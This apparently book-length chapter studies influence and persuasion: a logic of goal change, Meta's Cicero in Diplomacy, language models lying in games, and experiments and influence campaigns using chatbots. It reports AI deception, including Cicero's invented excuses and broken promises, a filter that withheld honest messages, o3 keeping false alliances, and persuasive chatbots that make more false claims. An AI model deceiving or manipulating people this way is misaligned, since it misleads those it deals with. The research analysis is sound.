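The definition of influence also has a logical weakness. For an agent in a relationship, it requires that the other agent has an attitude, that the first agent believes this, and that *if* the first agent believes this, it has the attitude too. Under ordinary logic, which the definition uses, the last condition is true whenever the first agent has the attitude, for whatever reason. Suppose Greta and Nils have both wanted to sleep well since long before they met, and each knows this about the other. By the definition, each influences the other to want it. The formula also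 doesn't require that either has gained a further reason for wanting it, though Panzarasa and colleagues can say that each has.

A test of the framework simulated the sale of a private company, in which a seller dealt with small investors and one active investor who might buy control. The seller earned more and conceded less when it sold to the small investors first, then used the price they had paid to justify its offer to the active investor. The runs were preliminary, and the simulated investors responded to such information in the way their designers had specified, so the result does not show how real investors would react.

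### New ends or only new means?

If Greta ends up wanting to eat vegetables, the adviser may have given her a new final goal, something she wants for its own sake, or only a new means to something she already wanted.

In most of the cases above, she wants vegetables only as a means to something else, such as healthier blood pressure, evenings with her friends or €100 off her premium, and would stop wanting them without it. Even the doctor's news only activates a goal she already had in conditional form. In the dinner example, one way of having dinner replaces another, and the goal of having dinner stays. More generally, a reason for wanting something has to appeal to something the hearer cares about, so an adviser who relies on reasons can only extend the goals the hearer already has.

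The argument leaves out influence that does not work through reasons. Panzarasa and colleagues describe husbands and wives who take on each other's desires out of love. If Nils loves gardening and Greta comes to love it too, her love for him may have caused the new desire even if she doesn't garden in order to be close to him, though one can insist that she does.

De Giacomo and Lespérance's logic also allows for new final goals. For technical reasons, every goal in it serves some other goal, but at the top is a trivial one, which requires only that whatever has happened so far has happened. A goal that serves only this one is in effect final. If Greta wants above all to live to a hundred, and she responds to someone else's proposal as an acceptor of the other's world, she can replace that ambition in the same three steps as her desire for a burger. The logic shows that conversation could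 conceivably change a final goal, but not that it often does.

Authority is a poor way to produce either kind of goal. Panzarasa and colleagues argue that a boss can impose intentions on a secretary but not goals, because the boss can see only what the secretary does. Similarly, an insurer can check whether Greta attends its diet programme, but not whether she wants to eat better.

One could test what she wants by taking away one of her reasons for eating vegetables. Suppose tablets bring her blood pressure down to normal, and the adviser tells her she no longer needs the vegetables for that. If she goes back to burgers, the vegetables were a means to lower her blood pressure. If she keeps eating vegetables, she may have come to want such a diet for its own sake, or she may just not want to give up the curry evenings.

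## Cicero at Diplomacy: reading and influencing other players at once

Greta's adviser had only Greta to persuade, and she was not trying to persuade it. In the board game Diplomacy, each player negotiates with six others, all of them trying to read and influence one another. The players run the great powers of Europe on the eve of the First World War, and win by controlling a majority of the *supply centres* on the map. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, the first program to play the full game, negotiations included, at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*.

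### Why players need one another

Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then secretly write an order for each of their units. All the orders take effect at once. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) explains that luck plays no part. Each unit has a strength of 1, each unit that supports it adds 1, and the stronger side wins.

Suppose England wants Belgium, where a German army is holding its position. One English army can't dislodge the German army alone, but with support from a French unit it wins two to one. England therefore depends on France and has to offer something France wants. France can promise support and then order something else, and England has to commit to its own orders before seeing France's. Since only one power can control a majority of the supply centers, even a good alliance may end in betrayal.

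Binding promises would make this easier. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, by a team at DeepMind, describes agents that agree on joint plans through binding contracts, which Cicero did not have.

Cicero also could not learn the game just by playing against copies of itself, as programs had done to master chess and Go. Copies can settle on habits that suit each other but make no sense to people. A program trained this way had already done badly with several human players, even in a version of Diplomacy without messages. The researchers therefore started from records of 40,408 online games, in which people had exchanged about 12.9 million messages.

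### From a plan to a message

Cicero negotiates in five steps:

1. *It predicts the other players' moves.* A model trained on human games estimates what people would do in this position after this conversation. Cicero then shifts the estimates towards moves that would serve each player's interests.
2. *It plans its own moves.* It picks the moves that should do best against those predictions, with a slight preference for moves that fit the conversation.
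3. *It decides what it wants from the other player.* It considers moves that the other player is likely to make or would benefit from, and picks the ones most useful to itself.
4. *It writes a message.* A language model receives both sets of moves, which the researchers call the *intent*, and writes a message to match.
5. *It checks the message.* Filters reject nonsense, messages that contradict the intent, and messages that would provoke reactions that make its planned moves less valuable.

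Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan.

The prediction in the first step follows roughly this formula:

P(move) ∝ τ(move) × exp(Q(move) ÷ λ)

Here τ is the probability that a person would make the move, Q is the move's value to the player, and λ determines how closely the prediction follows human habit. This is the formula for noisy rationality that Sam used in the kitchen, except that 1 ÷ λ replaces β and the prediction starts from human habit.

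The formula lets Cicero handle lies without trying to detect them. Suppose England promises to withdraw, and 80% of people who write such a message do so. If attacking and withdrawing are worth the same to England, Cicero puts the probability of withdrawal at 80%. That probability falls to about 60% if attacking is worth λ more than withdrawing, and to about 35% if it is worth 2λ more.

Cicero also has to keep track of who knows what. If it has arranged with Germany to attack England, it should not expect England to prepare for the attack. It therefore predicts each player's moves from the board and from its own conversation with that player.

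### An offer to England

In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England that both would gain from ending. An English withdrawal would help France, and England might agree to it. Cicero proposes that they stop fighting so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. Its next action depends on England's reply.

| England's reply | What Cicero works out | What Cicero plans |
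|---|---|---|
| It will leave the Channel if the French fleet goes back to the Atlantic | England will withdraw, with a probability of 85% | It withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast |
| It cannot trust France after all this fighting | England will attack, with a probability of about 90% | It attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast |
| It will leave the Channel if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | Moving those armies would leave France too exposed | It withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast |

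In the third case, Cicero accepts the peace but not England's terms. It responds to what England writes without simply believing it.

To teach the language model to match messages to moves, the researchers used a second model, trained only on exchanges that seemed truthful, to label the messages in the human games with the moves they implied. Experts then judged unfiltered messages written for 126 situations and found 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% when the language model saw the board but not the plan.

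### The 2022 league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. The website had told users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told them these games included a program.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. An even split among seven players would give each about 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. No in-game message suggested that anyone had recognised it as a program.

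The short turns may have helped Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues think time pressure may have kept players from becoming suspicious of its mistakes, and they expect longer negotiations to be harder for it. It is also impossible to tell from the league results whether Cicero won by talking well or by moving its units well.

### Persuasion or tactics?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. Annotators went through 8,878 utterances from human games and recorded the moves and alliances that players discussed in a machine-readable notation. About half, such as "Lemme think about your idea", contained no intended move. The researchers used these annotations to train a program that extracts intended moves from new messages.

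They then ran 24 games, with people playing 69 of the positions and Cicero playing the other 99. The people entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation, and the researchers took Cicero's plans from its records. They counted persuasion as successful if a player ordered a move that someone had suggested and that was not in the player's original plan. They counted a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a move and then did not order it.

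| Sender and receiver | Successful attempts at persuasion | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, although it persuaded people only about half as often as they persuaded each other. This suggests that it won mainly by tactics. But the players knew that programs were taking part and became good at identifying them, so they may have resisted Cicero's suggestions because they came from a program. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They also lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to each other.

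The measure also misses persuasion that stops a player from changing plans. If Cicero persuades a wavering ally to keep a truce, the ally's orders stay the same, so the count does not go up.

In a second test, copies of Cicero played 180 games against one another. Three of the seven copies in each game could send messages, which were either in ordinary English, only about moves, or picked at random from old games. Compared with random messages, the most useful kind added 0.2 supply centres on average, which may be due to chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. However, copies of Cicero are the hardest players to persuade, so this test gives little evidence of how much its messages helped against people. A better test would have a silent Cicero play against people who can still talk to one another.

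### Did Cicero deceive its allies?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. One of its designers went further and said it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game records and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar". Their examples include these:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported to Germany that they were ready to attack.
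- Also as France, it agreed with England on a demilitarised zone, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- After a ten-minute breakdown, a player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's training for honesty did nothing to prevent it from inventing a girlfriend. The training tied messages to intents, and intents contained only moves, so it did not cover a sentence about a phone call.

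The demilitarised zone is harder to judge, because Cicero made a new plan after every message. It may have planned to respect the zone when it agreed to it, then seen a better opportunity later. In that case its promise was not a lie, but England went on relying on a plan that Cicero had dropped. Partners with a joint persistent goal, like Asha and Ben in their convoy, would want each other to know about such a change. Cicero had no such goal, and one of its filters made it less likely to tell England.

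Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes the effect in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero planned something an ally would dislike, its language model drafted messages that were honest about the plan. The filter rejected them all because sending them would hurt Cicero's position, so Cicero sent nothing. If its plan for the next turn still included the alliance, it often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time. Players frequently accepted this excuse, at least the first time.

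Whether the silence was deception depends on the definition. If deceiving someone requires a false statement, Cicero deceived its ally only when it made the excuse. But a persuader can also deceive by deliberately keeping someone from losing a false belief. Cicero's filter came close to this, because it rejected honest messages based on how players would react to them. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as a program that hides information without an explicit model of its opponent. This understates what the filter did, since it predicted the other players' moves, though not their beliefs.

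Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which avoids the question of what a program believes or intends. This makes the word easier to apply to programs, but a few striking examples cannot establish that a program causes false beliefs systematically.

The North Sea case is the most difficult one for the designers. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because it had arranged the attack with Germany before it reassured England. A defender could reply that Cicero planned its own moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the intent came from a model that imitated what people would do, so the promise to England may have been something players typically say rather than part of a plot. Deciding between these readings would require knowing Cicero's plan when it wrote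 to England, which the messages alone do not reveal. But even the defender's reading means that Cicero promised protection with no plan to provide it.

The examples cast serious doubt on "never", but judging "largely honest" requires knowing how often Cicero was dishonest. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, their program flagged fewer broken commitments per message for Cicero than for people. However, only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it could not recognise a broken promise of alliance that mentioned no particular move.

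Rules about messages would not prevent all deception. Meta's Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. In one game against Zijlstra, it moved into his territory and then made amends by repeatedly ordering its units to support his, although the support had no tactical use. Zijlstra, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, said that he took the orders as an offer to work together and left himself a little exposed, and that Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

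### Language models at the table

Meta built Cicero to play only Diplomacy. In 2024, *Richelieu* described a Diplomacy player based on a general language model. Playing Germany in one game, it suspected that England's offer of an alliance was a trick to draw German units away. It pretended to accept, kept its units in Belgium and privately offered France peace. England then attacked Belgium, but the attack failed.

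Duffy, Paech and colleagues, in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), built software that lets language models play the full game without special training. The company Every ran dozens of games between leading models and reported the results in *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns, while Claude models tended to choose peace even when they were losing.

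Every's summary was that the best models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". "Learned" is misleading if it suggests that the game trained them. Their behaviour also depended on their instructions, and a later article from Every reports that GPT-5 did much better after the researchers switched to an aggressive prompt. The same article reports that o3 made hardly any more errors in its orders as the number of units grew, while smaller models made many more. Some models may therefore have won partly because they could handle a crowded board. As with Cicero, this makes it hard to tell how much of their success came from influencing other players.

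Other games give similar results. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret team kills the other players one by one while everyone votes on whom to execute. The models on the secret team coordinated elaborate bluffs, and their opponents reasoned together to expose them. But Patel found the models limited at long-term strategy.

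Researchers have also tested promises in simpler games. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. But *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models play more stably when they can exchange a short, non-binding message before each round. The two findings are compatible, because a message can help players coordinate where their interests overlap, even if neither would keep a promise that went against its own interests.

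These studies face the same problem as the dispute over Cicero. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), for example, measures deception by comparing what agents publicly declare with what they then do, so an agent that honestly declared its plan and later changed it looks the same as one that lied.

A record of the agent's reasoning can help distinguish deception from a change of mind. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) put models in charge of two nuclear powers in a crisis, where they could announce one intention and act on another. The models attempted both deception and intimidation, and wrote about 760,000 words of reasoning. If a model writes that it will announce restraint and then attack, the attack is more than a change of mind. But such records are not fully reliable, since Park and colleagues also describe models whose explanations of their answers left out the real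 reasons.

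## Chatbots that argue with people: how far beliefs move

Cicero could win at Diplomacy by moving its units well, so its wins are weak evidence of how far its messages changed anyone's mind. A controlled experiment can isolate that effect. Researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, randomly assign some of them to talk with a chatbot that argues for it, and then ask everyone again. Random assignment should make the two groups alike except for the conversation.

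### Nine minutes of politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind with 76,977 adults in the UK (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, 2025). They had 19 language models, from small free ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, argue for 707 political positions from both left and right.

Suppose Dora, a participant, rates her agreement with a position on housing at 40 out of 100. She then discusses the position with one of the models for as long as she likes, up to ten turns, and rates her agreement again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group gave ratings but had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the average final ratings of Dora's group and the control group.

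On average, the models moved people 9.4 points towards the position, and 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with it. The 9.4 is an average change in points, not the percentage of people who changed sides. It would be the same if everyone moved by 9.4 points or if one person in ten moved by 94 and the rest didn't move.

Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and talking with it moved them 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

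### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person. They measured size by the amount of computation used in the model's initial training.

To train for persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues first had models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made no significant difference. They then used a *reward model*, a separate program trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's beliefs. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The table uses the baselines in their accepted manuscript.

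| Change | Effect without it (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| Reward model, with open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The reward model made Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot and ignore the limits that large companies place on theirs.

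The effect of size is clear only among the open models, which the researchers all trained in the same way after the initial stage. Among commercial models, the developers' later training seems to matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* found no significant difference between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, but it had only three to five results for each group.

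Models told to use facts were more persuasive than models given any of seven other instructions, which included telling stories and appealing to the person's moral values. They also made more claims that could be fact-checked, and across the experiments each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

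Accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose. Only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about two percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personal information would move people 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A conversation with the most persuasive chatbot would therefore contain six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

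The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make things up did not make it more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, false claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

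### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a newer set of experiments, compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. Ordinary people could earn a £10 bonus for persuading well, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the topics.

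| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

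The AI models moved people about 13 points on average. The most persuasive of the 275 ordinary people, tournament performers and debaters moved them an estimated 9.9 points. A coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement after using it was small enough that it could have been chance.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each. The AI wrote 294 words per message in less than a second. When the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so this does not prove that making fewer claims made the AI less persuasive. But people's ratings of how much they had learned and how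 strong the arguments were fell about twice as much as their ratings of how well understood they felt.

A program that writes this fast has an advantage over a canvasser when messages are typed. The results also come from strangers who were paid to take part, and a friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than any of these persuaders.

Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

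In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants about the same issues again. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would probably not have kept doing so for this long, so some of the change in belief was real, though most of it did not last.

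### Does it help to know the person?

Personal information was the least useful of the four things that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025, although knowing what a person cares about should help in choosing arguments for her. They tried three ways of using this information. The first put the person's initial rating and her explanation of it into the model's instructions. The second trained the chatbot, and the third trained the reward model, on such explanations and nine facts such as age, gender and party. No method added more than one point to the persuasive effect.

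Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much larger benefit. 900 people had short debates with another person or with GPT-4, and some of these opponents received personal data about the participant they were debating. Gizmodo lists the data as gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This is equivalent to the 81.2% increase in odds that the paper reports (0.644 ÷ 0.356 is about 1.81).

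In that comparison, GPT-4 both replaces a person and has the data, so isolating the data's effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The paper originally reported a significant difference between the two (P = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error and changed the figure to P = 0.07, which is not significant. Its best estimate is that personal data raised the odds of higher agreement by 48.7%, with a plausible range from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. In the same terms as the 64.4%, GPT-4 with the data would beat GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time, with a range of 49% to 69%.

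The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Salvi and colleagues divided 900 people among 12 conditions, and about 75 people per condition is too few to measure a modest benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect an effect of less than half a point.

If personal data really did help more in the debates, this may be because a short debate has room for only a few arguments. Suppose there are ten arguments for a position and only one would move Dora. A debater who knows nothing about her and has time for three arguments has a 30% chance of using the right one, so knowing about her could more than triple his chances. A chatbot that makes all ten arguments will include the right one even without information about her. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention a similar idea as one possible reason why making more claims is more persuasive. Giving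 personal information to a chatbot limited to short messages could test this explanation.

A chatbot without personal data still learns about Dora during the conversation. If she writes that she is worried about her rent, it can respond to that, and knowing her age and party as well may add little. In an ideal case like the prosecutor's, it helps to know the judge's exact threshold for convicting, but a list of demographic facts is a much poorer partner model.

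Other results are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4's political messages, tailored to as many as nine personal attributes, persuaded no better than a good general message. In another, advertisements matched to people's personalities did slightly better, but this was judged by people's own ratings of how persuasive the advertisements were. The survey argues that researchers should ask which uses of personal information help and by how much, rather than whether it can help at all, since a persuader who has it can always ignore it. That reasoning holds for an ideal persuader, but a real one might use the information badly, for example by assuming that a pensioner cares only about pensions.

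The best-known success of tailored persuasion is an experiment Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024. GPT-4 talked with people who believed conspiracy theories, and addressed the particular theory each person held. According to the same survey, belief fell by about 21%, and the reduction was still present ten days and two months later. The figure measures the effect of the whole conversation, so it does not show how much the tailoring contributed. Later work, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite, found that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

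### From belief to action

Dora may come to agree that the voting system is unfair and still do nothing about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, chatbots tried to get participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and e-mail address on a separate page and agree to receive updates. The control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral topic.

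The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave £0.08 more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

The approaches that changed beliefs most did not produce the most signatures. Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best at raising support for the petition but the worst at getting signatures, increasing the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was not significant across either the eight strategies (0.18) or the 15 conditions of the first experiment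 (0.05).

Eight or fifteen conditions are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The result also compares strategies rather than people, so Dora's change of mind may still have affected whether she signed. Even so, the result shows that researchers cannot safely assume that the most persuasive chatbot in a study of beliefs will also be the best at getting people to act.

One reason may be that beliefs changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mostly from people who already did. A supporter already has the goal and may need only a plan or a prompt to act on it, much as Greta could want a better diet but not know what to cook. A chatbot can influence a supporter to sign without persuading her of anything about the issue.

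Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a UK fundraising firm who had previously raised money for Save the Children. After a conversation with the AI or a canvasser, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another chance to donate and found no lasting effect of either conversation. In this test, it seems that the conversations increased immediate giving without giving people a lasting goal of supporting the charity.

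All these actions required little of participants and took place during a paid survey. Voting requires more, and experiments have mostly measured what people think of the candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 participants before the 2024 US presidential election. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, which may not have changed any votes. The shift was less than half the average on political issues in the UK experiments.

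### Campaigns outside the laboratory

Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get people's attention. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI described two covert campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* and said it had banned the accounts behind them. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, written for The Record, that both campaigns spread their messages through supposedly independent people or organisations.

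The Russian operators ran a fake research institute, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They hired local people who apparently did research in good faith, without knowing whom they were working for. Like the two vandals hired by the same collector, the employees worked toward a plan that only their employer knew. The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments received few likes or replies.

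Neither the Russian nor the Iranian campaign seems to have depended on the long conversations that worked in the experiments. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of their work. ChatGPT seems to have mattered more to the Iranian operators, because it helped them write English that editors would accept.

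OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. The evidence for the Russian rating includes responses from journalists and officials. For example, during protests in Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording of a state water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government issued a denial.

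A denial shows that the story had spread far enough to worry someone in government. It does not show how many people in La Paz believed the recording, or how many stopped believing it after the denial. The number of articles and the size of an outlet's audience do not measure belief either. They put an upper limit on how many people a campaign could have reached through those outlets, but a reader may skip an article or disagree with it.

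To measure how a covert campaign affects beliefs, researchers would need to know who saw its material, what those people believed beforehand, and what similar people who did not see it believed afterwards. They rarely know any of this, because covert campaigns are usually discovered after they have run, and nobody assigned their readers at random. People who read an article hostile to Ukraine, for example, may already have been hostile to Ukraine.

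An opinion poll would seldom detect the effect of a persuasion campaign. Suppose 1% of a country's adults read a planted article, and it shifts their views by 6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as GPT-4o's written message did. The national average then moves by 0.06 points. If people's answers typically differ from the average by about 30 points, pollsters would have to question nearly four million people before the campaign and as many again afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Even then, they could not tell whether the campaign or other news had caused it.

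Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harm that generative AI might do to public information, and only nine claimed to measure any impact. Survey experiments can show what such material can do. Stanford HAI reports one that found AI can write persuasive propaganda, but its participants were given the text to read rather than coming across it on their own. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

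The operators' own records are not much better as evidence, since operators have superiors to impress. OpenAI found that the Russian operators' reports claimed credit for events they had not caused. In one claim that did check out, they said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera. A Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. The operators had prompted a politician to speak, but he may have held that view of Bandera's admirers for years.
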